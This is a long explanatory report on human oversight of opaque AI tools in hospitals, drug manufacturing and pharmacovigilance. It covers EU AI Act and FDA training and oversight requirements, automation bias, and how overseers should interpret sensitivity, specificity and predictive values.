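# Human oversight of opaque AI in clinical care and pharmaceuticals: what each role must be trained to do

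## What is human oversight of an opaque AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of assigning people to monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. These overseers can accept, correct or override the system's output, or stop the system. Hospitals use AI models to estimate which patients are in danger, medicine makers use them to sort good product from bad, and drug safety departments use them to extract facts from reports of harm. Doctors, nurses, quality staff and safety staff remain responsible for what happens next. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that users cannot trace how the model gets from input to output, so overseers often have to judge an output without that information.

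*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. By this definition, oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give that person a place in the organisation. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises the requirement.

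### Three working cases

Stanford Hospital uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score from the electronic patient records company Epic Systems. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the index uses 31 clinical measures from the patient's record to produce a number between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A higher number means a higher predicted risk that the patient will need a rapid response team (emergency staff who come to the bedside), move to intensive care, suffer cardiopulmonary arrest or die. When the number reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician receive an automated alert with instructions to hold a short structured discussion and work through a checklist. The hospital checked the index on 6,232 of its own patients, aiming to predict deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead, early enough to prevent it.

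If the index misses a patient, help comes late. Delayed transfers to intensive care and delayed calls to the rapid response team lead to more illness and death, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. False alarms do less dramatic harm, as each one takes a nurse and a doctor away from another patient. Even scores built with machine learning produce many false alarms.

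On a filling line for injectable medicines, cameras photograph each vial, software accepts or rejects it, and the machine automatically pushes rejected vials off the line. Quality staff monitor the line's performance, inspect samples and decide what happens to the batch. Defects range from missing stoppers and scratched glass to cracks and particles, which the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* classifies as critical. Older inspection software rejects good vials because it follows hand-written rules, and nobody can write a rule for every harmless variation. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado, a scientist at the drug maker Amgen, cites estimates that up to 20% of acceptable vials, and sometimes more, are rejected because the software mistakes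 glare for a crack or bubbles for particles.

Manufacturers hope that models trained on example images will do better. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) presents the approach as a way to combine the judgement of human inspectors with the speed and consistency of a machine. Rosati, Marchesini and colleagues apply neural networks to particles floating in the liquid. An error can waste medicine by rejecting a good vial, or lead to a patient being injected from a cracked or contaminated one.

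The last case comes from pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. These reports arrive as free text, scanned forms and articles, which staff must turn into structured records. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the international non-profit Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes a drug company's trial of a language model for this job. The company gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a template of the fields to fill. Other software then matched the model's answers to the permitted values and highlighted the key terms in the source document. The output is a pre-filled form, and a member of the case intake team checks every extraction.

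Such a form may hold the adverse event, the patient's details and the other medicines the patient was taking. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* lists these items as extractable from case narratives. If the model leaves out that the patient went to hospital, a serious case may look minor and wait in the wrong queue. One such omission may do little damage, but if it recurs across many reports, the company can be late to notice that a medicine is hurting people.

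### Two sources of opacity

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. These are different obstacles, and hospital risk scores include examples of both.

The Epic index is an ordinal logistic regression, a simple, old type of model. In its textbook form, it multiplies each measurement *x* by a fixed weight *b*, adds up the products (*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …) and converts the sum into the probability of an outcome on an ordered scale. Anyone who had the weights could redo the calculation with a calculator, but the index is opaque to outsiders because the weights are a trade secret. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic had not publicly shared details of the model's structure, parameters or training,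 whereas the National Early Warning Score, a competing score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is open to all. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* reports that the detailed demographics of the patients in the training data are not public either.

The eCARTv5 score predicts intensive care transfer or death within the next 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes how it was built from gradient-boosted trees. A model of this type adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Publishing every tree would help a statistician test the model, but a nurse still could not follow one patient's score through all of them. The neural networks that inspect vials are opaque in the same way. GPT-4 is opaque both because it is vastly complex and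 because OpenAI has not released its parameters.

The two kinds of opacity feel alike at the bedside, because in both cases the clinician sees a number but not how it was produced. A hospital can negotiate with a vendor for withheld documents, test results and access, but no contract will make a large neural network simple enough to understand.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS takes three terms for the division of work between people and machines from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Usage varies between sources, so it helps to fix the meanings:

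- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person takes part in each decision the model informs.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the model acts or returns results, and a person monitors and checks them.
- **Human-in-command:** people decide whether, when and how to use the system at all.

The language model is a human-in-the-loop system as long as someone checks every extraction. If the company checked only a sample, the same software would become a human-on-the-loop system. CIOMS expects a shift in this direction, with heavy checking at first that gradually decreases as confidence grows.

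Human oversight of vial inspection is on the loop from the outset because of the volume. A batch can exceed 500,000 vials or syringes, according to The Medicine Maker's *enhancing sterile drug quality with ai driven inspection*, which makes manual inspection impractical for most high-volume products. The overseer monitors the process and can do the job well without ever seeing a particular vial that went wrong.

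The hospital alert has a human in the loop only for patients who score 65 or more. Each time it fires, a nurse and a doctor decide what to do. When a patient scores below 65, the system sends no alert, and no person takes part in that decision. If the index scores a patient too low, that patient depends on staff who are watching for other reasons.

Human-in-command applies to all three cases, at a different level. Someone chose to buy the index and set the threshold at 65. Someone approved the camera system for one product and container, and someone decided that the language model may fill in forms but not judge whether the medicine caused the harm. In a comparable radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading of one head scan, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain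 groups of patients. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, the nurse who receives the alert both uses the index and oversees it.

### What makes oversight more than a signature

All these arrangements name a place for a person. None of them guarantees that the person can do anything useful there. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to work out what is missing. In their account an overseer is effective if, and only if, four conditions hold:

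- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
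- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that wins out.

Competence is not on the list because it works through the other items: a competent person is more likely to know what to do and to succeed in doing it. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because overseeing a factory robot takes different amounts than overseeing a university admissions tool. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it means each hospital or factory has to decide the amounts for itself.

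Gaube and colleagues approach the same problem through human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds when the overseer is able to act and the action is feasible at that moment. Combining the two accounts gives five things an overseer needs during a shift.

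| What the overseer needs | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Epistemic access | Information is available |
| Ability to judge it | Epistemic access | Overseer detects and interprets the information |
| Time | Epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power | Detection; feasible effort |
| Authority to refuse | Causal power | Overseer is able to act |
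| An action that can still change the outcome | Causal power | Intervention is feasible |

Every row also requires self-control and fitting intentions, since an exhausted or unwilling overseer will not make good use of any of the five. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links these conditions to the design of the work, and suggests that stimulating tasks and a sense of making a meaningful contribution could help overseers stay attentive and well-intentioned.

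In an invented example, a patient on a surgical ward at three in the morning is grey and confused, but the patient's deterioration score has stood at 48 for hours, well below the alert threshold. The score is based on old data because the latest observations have not yet reached the electronic record. An experienced nurse at the bedside sees the patient's state, knows that the score uses only what is in the record, has ten minutes to spare, and is authorised to call the rapid response team on her own judgement. She calls the team, they come, and the low score does no harm.

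If the nurse instead watches the ward from a central station that shows only the scores, she still has her experience and her right to call the team, but no reason to use either. A newcomer at the bedside sees the evidence but dismisses it because he believes the index already takes the patient's appearance into account. An experienced nurse with so many patients that she has one minute for each would recognise the problem if she stayed longer, but she leaves before she does.

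Lack of authority does harm more slowly. Suppose hospital policy requires a score of 65 or a doctor's approval before anyone calls the team, and the doctor on the phone asks for the score, hears that it is 48 and declines. The nurse's knowledge has had no effect. After a few such nights she may well stop looking so closely, and then lose her skill too. Finally, suppose she has full authority but the team is unavailable until morning. She judges correctly and calls on time, but the patient still gets worse. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to influence events a "pseudo-option", and give a broken stop button as an example.

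In every version, the record could show the same entry, with the score marked as reviewed at 03:10 and the nurse's initials beside it. An auditor who read only that entry could not tell the ward where oversight worked from the wards where it could not have worked.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Newcomers at the bedside show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even against other evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. The temptation to do so grows as the model improves. If nothing bad happens for a long time, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

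An overseer can do harm by rejecting correct outputs as well as by accepting wrong ones, and CIOMS warns drug safety staff to stay open to the possibility that an unexpected output is correct. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. A high rate of agreement with a good model is almost no evidence that an overseer is doing this. For example, if a model returned 1,000 outputs and 20 were wrong, a person who accepted them all would be right 98% of the time without catching any errors.

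Critics raise a more basic objection, which Sterz and colleagues take seriously. Organisations often adopt a model because they expect it to outperform their experts, then ask those experts to catch its mistakes. This makes sense only if the overseer has something the model lacks. The nurse in the example could see the patient, and a checker with the original report can compare it with the extracted form. The case for relying on overseers is much weaker when they see only what the model received and are worse at interpreting it. Experiments can test whether clinicians do catch wrong outputs.

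### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which can harm overseers. Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it, for example to check an extracted form against its source. Accountability for an outcome is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct once the result is known. Legal liability is exposure to legal consequences, such as having to pay compensation, and it depends on the country and the branch of law.

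The three can fall on different parties. In the drug company's trial, the case intake team does the checking and accounts for that work, while CIOMS places ultimate accountability with the marketing authorisation holder, the company with permission to sell the medicine. Accountability may make overseers more careful because they expect to have to explain themselves, but Sterz and colleagues observe that someone who must file a report after every override may prefer not to override.

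*Don't blame me* (2026) states that moral responsibility typically requires a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the decision. It adds that designers should make sure overseers have a meaningful choice. Sterz and colleagues also require self-control, and on that basis they describe an effective overseer as one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They caution against treating this description as a blueprint for the law.

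By that standard, the nurse who could not summon the team was not morally responsible for failing to do so, although checking the patient was her task and an inquiry might well ask her to explain what happened that night. The hospital bears much of the moral responsibility if it knew of the restriction and could have lifted it. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame can instead shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer, who becomes the scapegoat for a failure that he or she had no means to prevent.

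## What do the rules require of overseers and their training?

The European Union's AI Act contains two training duties for organisations that use AI. Article 4 covers everyone who works with any AI system, and since July 2026 it has required organisations to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent, but it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the main rule on clinical decision support concerns the software rather than the user. Software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets a professional independently review the basis of its recommendations.

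### AI literacy for all staff

The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Article 4 previously required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It now requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

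Much of the article is unchanged. It still covers other people who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, which could include agency nurses or contract safety staff. Employers must still take into account what these people already know, where they will use the system and which people it will affect. One generic course for a whole hospital therefore fits even the softened text poorly.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify the change on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller businesses. The old duty was less strict than this suggests, because "to their best extent" already left room for an honest failure. The EU has removed the "sufficient level", a standard against which an inspector could have compared what staff knew.

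Lewis Silkin advise organisations to document their training and awareness programmes, but do not think organisations need to certify each person's competence. More guidance should follow, since the amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives.

### What an overseer must be able to do

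Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do what paragraph 4 lists. The examples below do not come from the Act.

- **Point (a)** is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. A ward nurse would need to know that a deterioration score may rest on old data.
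- **Point (b)** is to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This is a duty about awareness. A nurse could describe the bias perfectly in a quiz and still follow a wrong score that night.
- **Point (c)** is to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. A nurse who sees a score of 65 needs to know whether it means a 65% chance of deterioration or only a position on a scale.
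- **Point (d)** is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A hospital policy that made emergency calls depend on the score would defeat this point, however well the provider had designed the software.
- **Point (e)** is to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar. Switching off a deterioration score silences its alerts, so the ward is safe only if staff have another way to find patients in danger.

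The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, so a provider can argue that a simple tool needs less. Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

Two other articles govern the material overseers learn from. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of patients. Article 9 requires the provider to supply training to deployers where appropriate, and to consider deployers' likely knowledge and experience.

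These rules do not ban opaque models. According to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the oversight rules aim to keep AI from operating in a "black box", but Article 13 requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Information on the system's ability to explain its outputs is required only "where applicable". A provider could therefore meet the standard with an opaque neural network, as long as users knew what the output meant and when to distrust it. Secrecy is harder to defend than opacity, because the provider must disclose accuracy and known limitations in any case.

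### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, for example a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. The Act does not define these four terms or prescribe a number of hours, a syllabus or an examination. A sensible starting point is to treat overseers as competent if they can do the five things listed in Article 14(4) with the particular system, in the place where the hospital uses it.

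Authority has to include the freedom to override described in point (d), but what counts as support is less clear. Time is the only one of the five things an overseer needs during a shift that neither article names. A hospital that left its nurses no time to check could still claim to have provided trained and authorised overseers. Legally, support probably includes enough staff to do the checking, but no court has decided this because the duty does not apply yet.

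The rest of Article 26 gives the deployer other tasks that somebody must learn. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. A ward nurse cannot do most of this alone, but she needs to know whom to tell when a score looks wrong.

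The wording suggests that the softer Article 4 has not weakened Article 26, even though both concern training and a hospital might offer one course to satisfy both. The sentence that rules out a guaranteed level begins "This obligation", which refers to the literacy duty in Article 4. Article 4 is about measures an organisation takes, while Article 26(2) is about qualities a person must have. The reasons in the recitals also concern only Article 4. Lewis Silkin also concludes that deployers of high-risk systems remain subject to the more specific requirements of Article 26(2).

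Suppose a hospital gives all its staff an hour of online AI training, and a new nurse completes it without learning what the deterioration score leaves out. The hospital may well have complied with Article 4. But if it makes her the overseer of that score once Article 26 applies, it has assigned the job to someone who lacks the necessary competence.

### Dates, and a power to limit the rules

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. On 7 October 2026, a hospital in the EU is therefore bound by Article 4 but not yet by the stronger duty in Article 26(2). That duty is settled law, so hospitals can prepare for it now, but patients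 cannot rely on it until it applies.

Some older systems may remain outside the Act for longer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a transitional rule under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the Commission wrote it before the postponement became law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter to publicly run hospitals.

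The new Article 2(13) adds further uncertainty because it allows the Commission to limit parts of the Act for high-risk products. It may do so only where the relevant product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, and only if overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules, called delegated acts, by 2 August 2027. These can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the instructions for use in Article 13 and the design duties in Article 14. They cannot limit Article 26, so the hospital's duty to assign competent people will not change.

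The Commission may find it hard to use this power on Article 14 for medical devices. Hogan Lovells note that the EU's Medical Device Regulation currently has no human oversight requirement, so nothing obvious could replace Article 14. That could change if the EU revises its device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking AI medical devices largely out of the AI Act, but the political agreement of May 2026 did not adopt this. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* describes the planned revision of the device regulations as a separate reform still under way. If the Commission did limit Articles 13 and 14, hospitals would still have to train their staff, but might have less information from the provider to base the training on.

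### Which systems count as high-risk

A system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and an independent body must assess that product. The second is when its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, unless the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task.

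Most clinical AI takes the product route. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that the device regulations require an independent body to assess all devices except those in the lowest class that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. According to RAPS, simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves are not high-risk. A deterioration score sold in the EU as a medical device would be high-risk if its class required independent assessment.

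Emergency triage is on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include software that ranks emergency department patients by priority without making a clinical assessment. Software that schedules appointments, confirms a patient's identity or estimates healing time for bed planning is not included. If a triage tool is also a medical device, Osborne Clarke expect both routes to apply. The hospital would then be wise to work towards the earlier date, in December 2027.

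A hospital can also become a provider under Article 25 if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients in its emergency department may have to meet all of Article 14's requirements for providers, including an interface that lets its own nurses oversee the system. A consultant's informal experiment could have the same effect if it became routine practice.

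Annex I's list of product laws, which the European Commission regards as exhaustive, includes laws on medical devices, machinery and toys, but none on medicines. The camera system that inspects vials is therefore not a safety component of a listed product merely because a cracked vial could hurt a patient.

Under the amended Act, AI that inspects vials does not become high-risk merely because its failure would endanger health. Article 6 now counts such AI as a safety component, while excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. But the component must still belong to a product that Annex I covers, and a vial of medicine is not one. The inspection machine might be covered as machinery, but Lewis Silkin report that the Omnibus has removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

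Drug safety monitoring does not appear in Annex III either, so a language model that fills in adverse event forms is unlikely to be high-risk. Of the report's three working cases, Article 26(2) is likely to apply only to the hospital score. The AI Act requires no more AI training for a drug safety officer than for an office worker who uses a chatbot, so any further requirements have to come from medicine-specific rules. These include the general rules of GMP, and a draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI. The CIOMS report offers guidance for drug safety.

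Drug companies still need to check, because some of their systems can be high-risk:

- A company that makes a regulated medical device, such as a diagnostic test, follows the same product route as any other device maker.
- In clinical trials, Osborne Clarke point to a system that captures patients' gait and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. Heart and brain recordings can also count as biometric data. The firm sees no exception for research use, although Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a company would need advice on its particular tool.
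- AI that evaluates employees can be high-risk as an employment system. The European Commission gives the example of software that scores staff on training modules when the scores feed into appraisals or promotion. A company that used AI to test its overseers and tied the result to their jobs could create a second high-risk system in the course of training people for the first. Software that only gives feedback to the employee on voluntary training falls outside this use.

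Adding a human reviewer does not take a listed use out of the high-risk category. Osborne Clarke read the draft guidelines as treating oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give the final interpretation. The consultation closed in July 2026, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

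### The American test for decision support

In the United States, whether software is regulated can depend on whether a human reviews its output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA calls software that meets the exemption "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as devices, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

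Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. One concerns its inputs. Software that analyses images, signals or patterns tends to count as a device, according to a summary by the CITI Program, a research training organisation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three. The software must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", rather than rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

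The last criterion is hard for opaque models to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet it, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. A doctor could learn a good deal from this, but a description of how developers tested a model does not by itself explain why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. For a large neural network, that explanation may be the most important part of the basis for the recommendation.

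The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and FDA staff replaced that version on 29 January. Two changes bear on oversight:

- Software may now more clearly offer a single recommendation, where the earlier reading favoured a choice of options. The consultancy behind Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxation.
- Time pressure no longer rules out the exemption almost automatically. Instead, the FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a professional can really review the basis, as the National Law Review explains.

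The change on time pressure brings the test closer to working conditions. A pharmacist with an hour to compare a dosing suggestion with a published guideline can review its basis, but a nurse with a collapsing patient cannot, even with the same explanation on the screen. The change on single recommendations may have the opposite effect, since a reader given one confident answer has less reason to look for an alternative.

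None of the four criteria for the exemption requires training. They concern the software's intended function, so a developer can meet them without knowing whether any doctor will open the explanation. The exemption therefore assumes that professionals are able and willing to check the software's output, and leaves hospitals to ensure that they are. EU law, by contrast, presumes that a risky system remains risky under human oversight, and regulates how the overseer is prepared. The European approach seems better suited to catching errors, provided that "necessary competence" comes to be defined in a way inspectors can test. Liability law governs who must pay when a patient is hurt.

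### Common principles for medicines

In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten shared principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles are not law, but they cover work from early research to manufacturing and safety monitoring, so they are relevant to systems that the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly do not cover.

The two agencies call for AI that is human-centric by design and for teams with expertise in both the technology and the work it will do. They also want developers to assess the complete system, including how humans interact with the AI. By that standard, excellent test results would not be enough for a vial inspection model if operators routinely dismissed its warnings.

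Context of use means the model's specific role and scope, including which question it helps to answer and why the company is using it. It is close to intended use in the AI Act. The agencies tie the amount of validation and oversight to this context and to the risk, and they ask for plain-language information for users on performance and limitations. They do not prescribe training for individual staff, but a company could hardly apply these principles if its overseers did not know what their model was for.

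| Rule | Who is bound | Training it demands | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual | Applies, in its softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | No course as such; the system must enable overseers to understand, interpret, override and stop it | Starts 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I); the Commission may limit it for some products |
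| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same start dates; outside the power to limit in Article 2(13) |
| US exemption for decision support software | Developers who want their software to count as non-device | None | In force |
| FDA guidance on that exemption | Nobody directly; it gives the FDA's reading of the law | None; it recommends information that helps professionals review the software | Final, version of 29 January 2026 |
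| EMA and FDA common principles | Nobody; addressed to those who develop and make medicines | None for individuals; teams should combine AI and subject expertise | Published January 2026, not binding |

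## What must an overseer know about a model's use and limits?

Overseers who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still learn what its developers built it to do, which patients they tested it on and how often it was wrong. This gives them grounds to doubt an output. Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, provides well-documented examples. Hospitals have used it for years, and independent researchers have tested it on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits.

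### Reading a statement of intended use

A statement of intended use should cover the model's task, population, inputs, users and setting, and what lies outside its scope. American documents call it the "indications for use". A recent example is the statement for the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 30 April 2026. The agency published its clearance letter with a summary that the company had prepared. The software monitors patients' electronic records and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" when its risk estimate crosses a threshold.

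| Element | What the documents state | What it means for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help to detect sepsis early, or predict sepsis developing within 24 hours; never the sole basis for deciding | A flag is a reason to assess the patient, not a diagnosis |
| Population | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis | Most flagged patients will not have sepsis |
| Inputs | 115 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and consult orders | Late entries can distort the result, and some inputs may reflect what a doctor already suspects |
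| Users | Licensed healthcare professionals | A bed manager should not sort patients by it |
| Setting | Emergency departments, observation units, general wards and intensive care | A nursing home is outside the tested use |
| Exclusions | No validation in children, labour or maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or unstabilised trauma patients | For these patients, neither a flag nor its absence has tested meaning |

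The exclusions are easy to miss because the formal indications do not list them. They appear only later, in a table that compares the device with an older product.

The company tested the device on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Reviewers identified sepsis in 233 visits, and the device flagged 185 of those at the right time, a sensitivity (the share of true cases a model flags) of 79.4%. Its specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) was 89.5%. The summary calls these measures positive and negative percent agreement because they compare the device with reviewers' judgement.

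Before the test, the company set a target that the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for each measure had to lie above 80%. The interval for sensitivity ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, so the device missed that target. The regulator cleared it on its overall performance, because the legal standard was substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. An overseer should not take clearance as proof that a device met its maker's goals.

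Marketing may not reflect a model's limits. In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a Bayesian Health executive calls missing a single case "catastrophic", but in the company's test, 48 of the 233 septic visits had no flag within the 24-hour window. That window includes time both before and after the onset of sepsis, so a flag that appeared hours after onset could count as a success. A nurse who assumes that every correct flag is an early warning may think she has more time to act than she does.

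The public summary leaves out several facts that an overseer would want:

- the level of estimated risk at which the flag appears
- how long before onset the correct flags typically came
- separate results for emergency departments, wards and intensive care
- figures for each demographic group, as opposed to a statement that no differences were statistically significant
- the names of the hospitals.

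A hospital can get some of this from the labelling, the information supplied with the device. When the FDA (2024) created this category of sepsis software, it required manufacturers to describe in the labelling the study sites, how to interpret the output, any groups for whom performance may differ and situations in which the device may perform worse than expected. This information helps overseers only if the hospital passes it on to them, and a purchasing department may well file it instead.

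### How use spreads beyond the tested purpose

The older product in that comparison, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, works like a laboratory test, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and requests one score. The developer did not intend the score for continuous monitoring or for tracking response to treatment, and had not validated it in intensive care.

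In a hypothetical example, an emergency department uses the score as intended and comes to trust it. When a patient moves to intensive care, a doctor there orders the score again because it was helpful the day before. The score has fallen, and a colleague takes this as a sign that the antibiotics are working. A month later, the unit's manager asks for daily scores to help decide which patients can move to an ordinary ward. Nobody decided to use the software for a new purpose, and the screen looks the same as it did in the emergency department. But the setting and the task have changed, so the published accuracy figures no longer apply.

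A model's use can also spread beyond what was tested. Developers may test an alert as a prompt to look at a patient, but a busy doctor may gradually come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. Training should therefore include cases in which the model does not apply, as well as cases in which its output is wrong.

### What 1,000 patients reveal about an alert

Even within a model's intended use, its flags can call for different responses on different wards, because the condition may be more common on one ward than another. For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients. If 10% of them have the condition, the model flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so half of the flagged patients are ill. If only 1% have it, the model flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so one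 in 12 flagged patients is ill.

| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition | What the number should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in total | 180 | 108 | How much staff time the ward sets aside for checking |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 | How many patients the checking can help |
| Share of alerts that are true | 50% | 8.3% | How strong a response a single alert justifies before anyone has seen the patient |
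| Ill patients without an alert | 10 of 820 | 1 of 892 | How far staff can relax when there is no alert |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. At 50%, an alert is as likely to be true as false, and the overseer should assess the patient fully and at once. At 8.3%, eleven of every twelve alerts are false, so an alert should lead to a quick, harmless check, with treatment only if the check supports it. The overseer must also keep taking alerts seriously after a run of false ones, because one in twelve flagged patients is ill. If the ward doesn't have the staff to do 108 checks to find 9 patients, it needs a different threshold or model.

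A missing alert means low risk on average, but staff should still act on what they see, as with the grey, confused patient who scored 48.

With prevalence as the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Authorised devices show the same effect. Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* describes software that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its sensitivity was 84.5% and its specificity 83.6%, yet only 30.5% of positive results were correct. These figures imply that about 8% of the people tested had the condition.

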